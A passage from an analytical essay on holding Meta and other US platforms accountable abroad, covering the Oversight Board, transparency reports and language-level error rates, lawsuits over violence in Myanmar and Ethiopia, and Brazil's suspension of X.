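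Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaigning organisation in Brussels, told AFP in an article carried by Dawn in December 2025 that moderation on Meta's platforms had "rather gotten worse" since the Board began. He said that effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster and have the power to change how the platforms work. It is hard to blame the Board for any decline, since moderation might have deteriorated further without it. His second point is fair, and the Board partly concedes it by admitting to "frustrations" and to never getting as much access or influence as it would like.

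The best argument for the Board is the rulings some foreigners have won from it. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, and Meta left it up. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take it down, an order no Cambodian court was likely to give. The Board also overruled three moderators who had approved a video exposing men in Nigeria whom a crowd had beaten for allegedly being gay. Gay sex is a crime in Nigeria, so the men could hardly have gone to the police, and an American court would probably have dismissed a suit against Meta because of Section 230.

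These victories also show how little the Board can do beyond a single post. It recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months, and Meta refused. The Nigerian ruling was possible only because someone with an account reported the video and appealed, since the Board does not take appeals from people without one. The Kenyan shopkeeper's neighbour, whose address a stranger posted, would have had to find a Facebook user willing to report the post and appeal for him, and the crowd would have reached him long before the Board ruled.

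The Board's caseload was small by choice, because a larger body could hear many more disputes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and other services. But European law created this route for appeals, only people and organisations in the EU can use it, and the centre's decisions do not bind the platforms.

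## Transparency reports and the Santa Clara Principles

Few users get a ruling from the Oversight Board, but anyone can read what Meta publishes about its own decisions. Accountability requires standards, information and sanctions. A platform that publishes information about its conduct is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can also act on that information.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists roughly 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the European Union in six months, and about 786,000 posts restored. Those totals did not show that the complaint form gave users no room to say why they disagreed. The European Commission raised the problem in October 2025. According to tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*, the Commission made Meta's promise of a longer text field and up to three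 attachments legally binding a year later, but only users in the EU benefit.

### From government requests to company decisions

The first transparency reports covered requests from governments. In April 2010 Google (2010) published the number of requests it had received from governments in the second half of 2009 to hand over user data or remove content, and said it believed that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship". Dark Reading's *Google Tool Reveals Government Hunger For Data* reports that Brazil made the most requests for data, 3,663, followed by the United States with 3,560, and that China was not on the list.

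Google could not yet say how often it handed over the data. Its next report gave more detail on removals. Consumer Watchdog counted 80 court orders among 128 removal requests, apparently all from American authorities, and Google had complied at least partly about 82% of the time.

Companies can report on governments more easily than on themselves. YouTube and Facebook did not publish regular counts of what they removed under their own rules until 2018. Meta's reports now also estimate prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first of these to include precision, the share of removals that were correct.

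### What the principles ask for

In 2018 a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics met in Santa Clara, California, and wrote down what users should expect from companies that moderate their content. Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* lists the three original demands, usually called numbers, notice and appeal: a company should publish how many posts it removes and accounts it suspends, tell each affected user the reason, and let them appeal.

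Few people had helped write these demands, and critics, particularly from outside the United States and Western Europe, asked for changes. After consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals, a larger coalition published a second version of the Santa Clara Principles in 2021. It asks that whoever decides on a post or an appeal understand the language and political context, and that companies publish figures on where their moderators are and which languages they speak. It also asks for the accuracy rates of automated systems and how those rates differ between languages.

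The revision also covers posts that a company removes under its own rules after an official reports them, which Meta's figures on local law leave out. Under the revision, companies should count these cases, name the state body and tell the user. But they are expected to give general figures on removals by country or region only "if available", so a company that has not compiled them can easily justify leaving them out.

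Twelve major companies have endorsed the principles, including Apple, Meta, Google, Reddit, Twitter and GitHub. They faced no penalty for falling short, and the coalition behind the principles concluded that "very few companies have fully met the demands". In 2023, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh checked platforms' reports against the principles. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), that audit found mostly aggregate figures, little explanation of method and uneven disclosure of government requests.

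### Reading a report in Nairobi

Suppose the Kenyan shopkeeper wants to know how well Meta moderates posts in Swahili. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026 would tell her that precision averaged around 91% on Facebook, so about nine in every hundred removals were mistakes. She could not have learned this from Meta's 0.1% estimate. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

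A separate report on Meta's website shows how many posts the company hid in each country because of local law. But readers can't find out how many posts Meta removed in Kenya under its own rules, how many Swahili removals were wrong or how many reviewers read Swahili. When Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025, it did not say which countries or languages were affected.

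Platforms tend to publish more local detail where a law requires it. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists publications required by the EU, India, Türkiye, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Texas, among others, but none required by an African country.

The precision figure may not cover Swahili. To calculate it, Meta samples removed posts and has people label each one as a real violation or a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the samples come from "multiple languages", which it does not name, and produce one global estimate.

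Precision also measures only what Meta removes. If Meta leaves up a post with someone's address and a false accusation, the figure does not change. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* objects that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. That is true of the number of mistakes, but precision is a ratio, so it improves only if the company stops making the removals most likely to be wrong. Meta tried to do this in January 2025, when it set its software to act only at higher confidence, which probably left more harmful posts up.

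### How an average can hide a bad local record

In a hypothetical example, a platform removes a million posts in each half of a year, 950,000 in languages its systems handle well and 50,000 in one smaller language.

| Invented example | Removals in each half | Wrong in the first half | Wrong in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered languages | 950,000 | 66,500 (7%) | 47,500 (5%) |
| Smaller language | 50,000 | 20,000 (40%) | 30,000 (60%) |
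| All languages | 1,000,000 | 86,500 (8.65%) | 77,500 (7.75%) |

Global precision rises from about 91% to about 92%, so the platform can truthfully report progress, even though the chance that a removal was a mistake rises from 40% to 60% for people who post in the smaller language.

The platform could find this out with fairly little effort. A random sample of 10,000 removals would include about 500 in the smaller language, enough to estimate the error rate in that language to within about four percentage points. A language that accounts for only one in a thousand removals would supply about ten, so the platform would have to collect extra examples in that language.

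Nobody outside Meta knows whether its real error rates differ this much. Some employees told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that the AI systems replacing human moderators misjudge context, especially outside English. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports Meta's reply that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers. This figure is also an average from internal tests, and Infobae could not find out which languages they covered. According to Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026), the company has also tested systems that work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. If these systems work well, Swahili speakers could gain more than English speakers, but the number of languages covered does not show how accurate the systems are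 in each.

### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish figures by language. Meta's report for the first half of 2025 gives the number of reviewers for each official EU language and an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers, Facebook and Instagram | Overturn rate, Facebook |
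|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| Portuguese | 2,154 | 16.5% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

These figures are hard to compare directly because the large Spanish and Portuguese teams also cover other parts of the world, while Meta has additional English reviewers for reports from outside the EU. It also has about 4,600 reviewers for material such as nudity, which they can usually judge in any language. Even so, the differences within Europe are large. Meta had one Polish-language reviewer for about every 180,000 Facebook users in Poland, and one German-language reviewer for about every 58,000 in Germany and Austria.

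The overturn rates are harder to interpret because they count a mistake only if Meta later restores the post. A low rate can mean that the software is accurate, that few people appeal or that nobody at Meta can read the appeal. The low rate for Irish is therefore weak evidence of good moderation. Spanish has the most reviewers and one of the highest rates, perhaps partly because those reviewers catch more of the software's errors.

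Meta's headline overturn rate for Facebook and Instagram combined was 4.1%, lower than the Facebook rate for any of the 24 languages. The two measures cover different material, so both can be correct, but a Maltese user who saw only the headline rate would not have known that Meta reversed almost a quarter of automated removals in her language.

A legal duty to publish does not guarantee reliable figures. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports under a common EU format, which eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages, and X for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their accuracy figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained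 only about 170,000 of them.

Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall for its automated moderation. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that a system catches, so Facebook's software missed nearly half of them. Both figures can be correct because most posts break no rule. If one post in 10,000 does, software that misses half the violations and makes no other mistakes classifies 99.995% of posts correctly. Without the recall figure, which EU law requires, the system would have looked nearly perfect.

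### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can check some of what a company reports if they can study the posts themselves, but this has become harder. Journalists and researchers relied on CrowdTangle for this until Meta closed it in August 2024. Twitter gave academics free access to large amounts of data but ended it in 2023, after Musk bought the company. Its cheapest package for large-scale use then reportedly cost $42,000 a month, more than many university researchers could pay for a whole project.

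Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can apply to use it, but most commercial newsrooms cannot. Turner writes that Meta continued to expand access in the second half of 2025. Meta has good reason to control access more closely, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected Facebook users' data. But this control also lets Meta set the terms on which researchers can study it.

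European law gives researchers a right to some public data, but only to study risks within the EU. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had imposed "burdensome procedures and tools" on researchers seeking this data, according to TechYes, and both companies could face fines. A researcher in Nairobi who wants to check how Meta treats Swahili posts has no comparable regulator to complain to.

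Campaigners can collect cases from users instead. Infobae reports that one group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 514 incidents of suspected censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The rise is worrying, but some of the removals may have been correct, and more people may have reported cases because they had heard of the group.

### Whether publication changes conduct

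Publishing data can change companies' behavior even without a regulator. Google began reporting which email providers encrypted messages on their way to and from Gmail to make them harder for others to read. Google's *A new look for our Transparency Report* says that the encrypted share then rose from 73% to 88% for outgoing mail and from 61% to 88% for incoming mail. Encryption was already spreading after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, so the report probably deserves only part of the credit. But it named providers, so customers could compare them.

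Meta's record offers some support too. When Meta first published precision, it said the figure would "hold us accountable for continued improvement", and Instagram's precision then rose from just over 87% to around 92% in less than a year. Meta was also replacing its moderation systems, so precision might have improved anyway. Meta also sent more users the notices about government reports that the Oversight Board had asked for. Turner says the notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over one year. The Board's pressure probably mattered more here than publication alone.

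There is less evidence that publication restrains governments, as Google originally hoped, and governments that are proud of their censorship have little reason to fear it. Government requests to Meta for user data rose by 16.3% in the first half of 2025, to 374,516, with India making the most. In the United States, 77.3% of requests came with an order forbidding Meta to tell the user. Posts hidden under local law fell from 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to about 27 million a year later, but Meta again attributes this mainly to Indonesia.

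A company can also easily cut back its reporting when no law requires it. The 2021 principles recommend quarterly reports, and Meta published its enforcement figures every quarter until 2026, when it switched to twice a year. It cited the growing number of reports that regulators require and the timing of those due under EU law. The shopkeeper in Nairobi now waits longer for Meta's global figures, and the reports required by EU law give her no figures about Kenya.

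## Lawsuits by foreign victims of violence

People in Kenya cannot make Meta publish its error rate for Swahili, but a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and pay damages. Lawsuits could therefore provide the information and sanctions that the Oversight Board and voluntary reports leave out. Victims of violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia have sued Meta, but neither case has reached trial.

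### What a plaintiff has to show

A foreign victim's lawsuit against a platform must meet five conditions to succeed. The court must have jurisdiction, meaning power over the company and the dispute. The company must have had a legal duty to protect people like the victim, and its breach of that duty must have caused the harm. The victim must sue before the time limit expires, and the company must not be immune under any law.

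Companies usually argue first that the court lacks jurisdiction, that the suit was filed too late, or that they are immune, because a judge can often rule on these points before examining the evidence. If a company wins on any of them, it may never have to hand over its internal records, and the court doesn't decide whether its service contributed to the violence.

### What investigators found in Myanmar

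The Rohingya had unusually good evidence of Facebook's failures. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and called the company's response slow and ineffective. The investigators regretted that Facebook could not give them figures on hate speech in Myanmar. They did not decide to what extent posts had led to violence, and asked for an independent examination of the question.

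Facebook had meanwhile hired BSR, the consultancy that later reviewed its Arabic moderation. In a 2018 report, BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Facebook publicly agreed.

These findings strongly suggest that Facebook helped hatred to spread and reacted too slowly. They are less useful in a claim for damages, because they do not link the burning of any particular village to particular posts. Facebook agreed that it should have done more, but in doing so it did not accept a legal duty.

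### The Rohingya in an American court

In 2021 a Rohingya refugee sued Meta in California for at least $150 billion on behalf of a large group of victims. The military had detained her father in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. She alleged that Meta had arranged for phones in Myanmar to come with Facebook installed, but had too few competent moderators and no way to report posts in Burmese. She also alleged that a ranking system introduced in 2009 favoured hateful posts because people reacted to them more, and that those reactions encouraged the people who posted them to write more.

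Meta has its head office in California, so jurisdiction was not a problem, but the district judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed the two-year deadline to sue. Even if the two years had started with BSR's report, the suit would have come about a year late. People who have fled a genocide may well need more than two years to find a lawyer and learn how a ranking system works.

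The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in April 2026 for a different reason. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), three judges held that Section 230 barred every claim. That law stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of its users' posts.

The Rohingya plaintiffs had tried to avoid Section 230 by asking the court to apply the law of Myanmar, the state that had persecuted them, because that law has no such immunity. Under California's test for choosing between two countries' laws, a court considers whether the laws differ, whether each country has a real interest in applying its own, and which country's interest would suffer more if the court applied the other's law. The plaintiffs failed on the second point. Their own expert could not find any case in Myanmar about a social media company, and the statutes they cited did not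 deal with platforms' liability for users' posts. The court accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people, but did not find enough evidence of that interest in its law.

Under this reasoning, a suit might have a better chance if the foreign country had a clear statute on platform liability. But Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, argued in a separate opinion that foreign law could never displace Section 230 in such a case, because California cannot use its own rules to avoid a federal statute. The court left that question open.

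### Whose speech a recommendation is

The plaintiffs also argued that Facebook was a defective product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court had allowed such a claim over a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast a user was travelling and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The Rohingya's harm, unlike the harm in that case, depended on what people had posted. The judges compared a hateful post with a recipe for a traditional Rohingya fish curry, which would have hurt nobody however widely Facebook promoted it.

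The court followed its own earlier rulings that recommending posts is part of publishing them. It also treated the ranking system as neutral, because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the system handled anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts that drew the same reactions.

All three judges nevertheless thought that their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would treat a recommendation as the company's own message, which Section 230 does not protect. Another federal appeals court took this view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a choking challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. The argument builds on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated arranging a feed as a form of expression. If a feed counts as the platform's own speech when Texas tries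 to regulate it, the argument goes, it should also count as the platform's speech when a victim sues.

In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman (2026) answers that publishers have always chosen what to promote. He thinks an exception for recommendations would leave Section 230 protecting little more than file storage. His point is strong for incitement claims, which always depend on what somebody else wrote. Berzon's approach is also risky for victims, because if the ranking is Meta's own speech, Meta can claim First Amendment protection for it.

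Future plaintiffs might do better with the narrower claim that a platform's tool for reporting posts is defective. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 does not necessarily bar such a claim. The Rohingya had said that users could post in Burmese but report posts only in English. But their lawyers mentioned this once in their opening brief and did not defend it against Section 230 in their reply, so the court treated the argument as forfeited. Speakers of another language that Meta's reporting tool does not support could still raise it.

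The plaintiffs have asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request in June 2026, the latest reported step (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Goldman points out that the appeals court never decided whether the suit was filed too late, so a narrower reading of Section 230 would not by itself revive it.

### Helping someone else commit a wrong

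Even if Congress repealed Section 230, a victim would have to show that Meta had done something unlawful. One possibility is aiding and abetting, which the Rohingya's amended complaint also alleged. The Supreme Court made this hard to prove in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).

A gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in the first hours of 2017, and Islamic State claimed the attack. American relatives of a Jordanian victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They said the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their services, but had failed to remove the group and had recommended its posts.

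The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had offered Islamic State the same services as everyone else, and their algorithms had matched its posts with interested users as they would any other content. Leaving the group's accounts open was not enough without a duty to close them. The relatives had also shown hardly any connection between the services and this particular attack.

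A company that gave a violent group special treatment might still be liable. But only US nationals and their survivors or heirs can sue under the terrorism law, so most victims in Myanmar or Ethiopia could not use it.

### The end of the Alien Tort Statute as a route

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim over a wrong that violates international law. Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed foreign plaintiffs to sue a foreign torturer. Human rights lawyers then began using it to sue companies. From 2004, the Supreme Court closed off most of these suits. It first limited which violations could count, then excluded conduct abroad, foreign corporations, and cases in which a company had done little more in the United States than run its general business.

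On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, the US Supreme Court further restricted suits under the Alien Tort Statute. The plaintiffs practised Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned. They said that Cisco, a Californian technology company, had designed a surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to find and torture them. Cisco denied this. The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under the statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such suits can interfere with foreign policy. It left in place only the old assumption that foreigners may sue over piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

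The Court also held that a 1991 law on torture does not cover people who merely help a torturer. According to AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*, the Trump administration sided with Cisco.

A victim who could prove that a platform had knowingly assisted a genocide would therefore have no claim under the Alien Tort Statute. Few plaintiffs had ever won a final judgment under the statute, but the majority acknowledged that many had obtained large settlements, and future plaintiffs lose the bargaining power to negotiate them. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who supported the plaintiffs, criticises the decision in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Victims can still sue under the ordinary law of a US state, but Section 230 was an obstacle when the Rohingya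 did so.

### A killing in Ethiopia and a court in Kenya

Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in northern Ethiopia. During the war between the government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Front. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that users called him a "snake", and that some urged others to act quickly, complaining that the posts would only warn him. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first such post, men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

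The accusation was false, according to *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026), and the posts gave the professor's home address and university department. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing.

He sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. His fellow petitioners are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International who says posts falsely accused him of working for the Front. The petitioners want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

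The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reports that Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya and that the dispute was about Ethiopia. On 3 April 2025, Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected Meta's request to strike out the petition. Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya’s High Court on Thursday* explains that he based jurisdiction on the moderation work that the outsourcing firm Sama had done in Nairobi.

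The ruling did not establish that victims can always sue in their own country. Meareg Amare lived and died in Ethiopia, and the case is in Kenya because people there moderated Facebook posts. Kenya is a sensible place to judge their work, but basing jurisdiction on where moderators work gives Meta some control over where it can be sued. Meta told the court that Sama stopped this work in March 2023. That should not affect a case about a killing in 2021, but for future victims, the moderators may have moved to another country or software may have replaced them.

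Winning on jurisdiction also does not guarantee a quick hearing. Kenya's Court of Appeal had already allowed former Facebook moderators to sue Meta over their dismissal, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. But allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court postponed its rulings in their cases in February 2026. In Abrham Meareg's case, the judge asked the Chief Justice to appoint a larger bench and Meta sought permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, five years after the professor was killed, for Meta to oppose new evidence. No court had yet considered whether Facebook contributed to his death.

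Section 230 does not bind Kenyan judges. But if they awarded billions, Meta might not have enough money in Kenya to pay, and the petitioners might have to ask an American court to enforce the rest. Meta could then argue that the judgment conflicted with American public policy, as set out in Section 230. The Kenyan government may not help the petitioners either. Gathimba argues that it wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side.

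### Hosting, failing to remove and amplifying

The common claim that Facebook "caused" violence can mean that it hosted a post, failed to remove it or showed it to more people, and each of these requires different evidence.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook hosted the post | The attackers acted on something they or their informants saw there | Copies of the post, the attackers' phones, witnesses |
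| Facebook failed to remove it | Meta knew or should have known of the danger, had time to act, and could have prevented the attack by acting | Dated complaints, moderators' records, staffing by language |
| Facebook amplified it | Ranking brought the post to people who would otherwise have missed it, and this led to the attack | Records of who saw the post and why, and an estimate of its reach without ranking |

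It is easy to show that the platform hosted the posts about the professor, but hard to show that they contributed to his killing. The men followed him from the university, so they may not have needed his address. But the posts also gave readers a reason to kill him, and the calls to hurry suggest that some were considering it.

The claim that Meta failed to remove the posts looks more promising. Three weeks should have been enough time to delete them, and dated complaints from the son would show that Meta knew about them. Meta could reply that by then other people had copied the accusation or already believed it. The outcome may depend on when the first complaint arrived.

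Meta alone has the best evidence on amplification. Suppose its records showed that 20,000 people would have seen a post without ranking and that 100,000 saw it with ranking. If one reader became the killer because of the post, and every reader was equally likely to do so, there would be an 80% chance that he was one of the 80,000 who saw it only because of ranking. If ranking had raised the audience to only 30,000, the chance would be one in three. Civil courts commonly ask whether something is more likely than not, so on these assumptions ranking would have to more than double the audience to meet that standard.

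These assumptions probably favour the plaintiff. People who already hated the victim were more likely to follow the accounts that attacked him, and so to see the post even without ranking. They were also more likely to act on it. A court would therefore need to know who the readers added by ranking were, as well as how many.

The long campaign of hatred in Myanmar makes it more plausible that Facebook increased violence overall, but also harder to show what would have happened to a particular family without Facebook.

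### Meta's defence and the danger of removing too much

Meta says it invests heavily in content moderation. In the American cases, it has also pointed out in its defense that other people wrote the posts and committed the violence. Those people bear most of the blame, but the law often holds more than one party responsible for the same harm, so Meta could still share responsibility.

A better argument against broad liability is that platforms would delete too much. If the victim of a post can sue but the author of a deleted post cannot, a cautious company will delete when in doubt, just as companies refuse lawful customers to avoid breaking sanctions. During the Ethiopian war, a post naming a commander and accusing his soldiers of a massacre could have been valuable evidence or a call for revenge. A moderator who could not tell which would have had good reason to remove it. Anyone who wanted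 to hide the massacre could also have complained about the post to get it removed.

Even lawsuits that platforms eventually win can be expensive. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit" (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). A company that loses an early argument about Section 230 must now usually wait until the end of the case to appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that this also burdens small services, which are less able to pay for years of litigation.

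These are good reasons not to make platforms liable for everything they host. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a duty to act quickly when someone reports a threat that names a person and gives his address, or a duty to offer a reporting tool in every language the platform serves. A company could also stop recommending a doubtful post without deleting it. The author would still lose readers, but people looking for evidence of a massacre could find it.

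### What courts and votes can each do

A court can help one person against a company with three billion users. Anyone who can show a legal injury may sue, which largely avoids the boundary problem. Abrham Meareg does not have to persuade a majority that his father's life mattered, and his father need not have had a Facebook account. Votes would have been much less useful to the Rohingya, because even if all of them had been able to vote in American elections, they would have made up less than 1% of the electorate.

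But courts usually act after the harm, and only for people who can prove what caused it. Voters can support a rule that prevents harm without proving who would otherwise have died. They also choose the legislators who decide what courts may hear. Congress created Section 230 and could narrow it. After the Cisco ruling, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Paul Hoffman, said it was now up to Congress to let victims sue.

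American voters also have officials who can sue on their behalf, as the states did to win their August 2026 settlement with Meta. The settlement did nothing for Abrham Meareg, who had been waiting almost four years for a court to hear his case, according to Antena 3's *Meta plătește 18 miliarde de dolari în SUA, dar scapă de răspundere*, which relays a *Guardian* article.

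## Brazil, India and Nigeria against US platforms

Governments can put pressure on a US platform in ways that a bereaved son suing Meta for damages cannot. They can freeze its bank accounts, threaten its employees with prison or block its service nationwide, and Brazil, India and Nigeria have all used powers of this kind. Their citizens cannot vote in US elections but can vote at home, so a government that can make a platform obey might give them an indirect say in the platform's rules.

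### What makes a platform obey

Sovereignty over a platform means a state's practical ability to make the platform obey local law. Any state can pass a law about what Facebook may show, but many struggle to enforce one against a company that keeps its managers and money in California. A state has this sovereignty to the extent that it can get the company to do what it would otherwise refuse to do.

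Governments can most easily put pressure on a platform through its local employees. In May 2021 police visited Twitter's offices in and near Delhi after the company labelled a post by a spokesman for India's ruling party as manipulated media. A manager who could go to prison has good reason to urge head office to comply. A company can protect its staff by closing the office, so some countries require foreign platforms to keep a local representative.

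A state can also freeze a platform's local bank accounts or cut off its advertising revenue. Turkey banned advertising on Twitter in January 2021, after the company failed to appoint a representative. Two months later, Twitter agreed to set up a Turkish legal entity.

Network blocking is more drastic. The state orders telecom companies to stop carrying traffic to the service, though people can often get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Apple and Google can also remove an app from their stores in one country. This stops new users from installing the app but leaves it on phones that already have it. The state also needs these two other US companies to cooperate.

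Every one of these levers works better in a large market, because the company has more to lose by leaving.

### The suspension of X in Brazil

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to block users whom he linked to misinformation about the January 2023 riot by supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro. International IDEA's *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil* (2024) reports that Musk refused and called the orders censorship. In mid-August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, leaving the court no local staff to threaten. X then failed to name the local representative that Brazilian law required, and on 30 August Moraes suspended the service nationwide.

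Moraes also froze the assets of X and of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet provider, to secure payment of X's fines, according to the German broadcaster DW. Starlink was a separate company, so its customers and other investors had reason to complain about being penalized for X's disobedience. Moraes at first told Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, but withdrew that instruction within hours. He kept a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who reached X through a VPN.

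According to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024), an update to X's app in September let Brazilians use the platform again despite the block, and the Supreme Court ordered the telecom regulator to suspend servers run by Cloudflare and other firms that carried the traffic. Cloudflare serves many unrelated websites, so a poorly targeted block could have cut Brazilians off from much more than X.

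X gave in at the end of the month. Interaksyon's *Musk’s X gets OK to resume service in Brazil* reports that the company named a Brazilian lawyer as its representative and began blocking the accounts. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that X then paid its fines into the wrong bank account. X had to correct the mistake before Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days.

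The fines came to only about $5.2 million, so losing one of X's largest markets probably mattered more to Musk. Semafor's *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk’s X following disinformation fight* (2024) cites X's count of more than 21 million active users in Brazil. Rivals gained from the ban, and the smaller service Bluesky said it added 2.6 million users within a week. But CBS News reports that neither Bluesky nor Meta's Threads came close to X's audience, so Brazilians who moved probably lost most of their readers.

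### A new rule on liability

In June 2025 the Brazilian Supreme Court also changed the general law on platform liability. Under the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. The Court held by eight votes to three that this rule was partly unconstitutional. A platform can now owe damages if it ignores a victim's complaint about an unlawful post, although a victim of defamation still needs a court order. For the gravest material, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and calls for a coup, the platform must act without waiting for a complaint and is liable if it systematically fails to do so. The Court also presumes that platforms are liable for unlawful advertisements and for unlawful posts spread by bot networks.

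This rule would help someone like the Kenyan shopkeeper's neighbour if the post called for violence against him, but perhaps not if it only falsely accused him.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, objects that the ruling will increase already heavy demands for removals. According to his report, as quoted in Estado de Minas' *Trump usa tarifaço para defender big techs contra moderação no Brasil* (2026), Meta restricted about 9,800 items under Brazilian court orders in the second half of 2025. That is about 0.04% of the 27 million restrictions Meta imposed worldwide under local law in the same period. But court orders are a poor measure of the ruling's effect, because a company can delete a doubtful post to avoid damages without waiting for an order.

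### What Brazil has paid

In July 2025 Trump imposed a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in retaliation for the prosecution of Bolsonaro, whom prosecutors accused of plotting a coup (Outlook India's *Why Is US Threatening Brazil With 25% Tariffs* (2026)). That month the Treasury also sanctioned Moraes under a programme for serious human rights abusers and corrupt officials, and in September it sanctioned his wife. Moraes therefore faced the same loss of American services as the judges in The Hague. The Brazilian court still convicted Bolsonaro that September, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on the couple in December 2025.

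The tariffs have lasted longer, though on a different legal basis. The US Supreme Court struck down the first ones in February 2026, but Greer's office, USTR, was already investigating what it called "Brazil’s attacks on American social media companies" (USTR, 2025). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the office penalise foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and a burden on US commerce. USTR made that finding about Brazil on 1 June 2026, objecting to secret takedown orders, heavy fines and the closure of "a site altogether" (USTR, 2026). It imposed a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods on 15 July.

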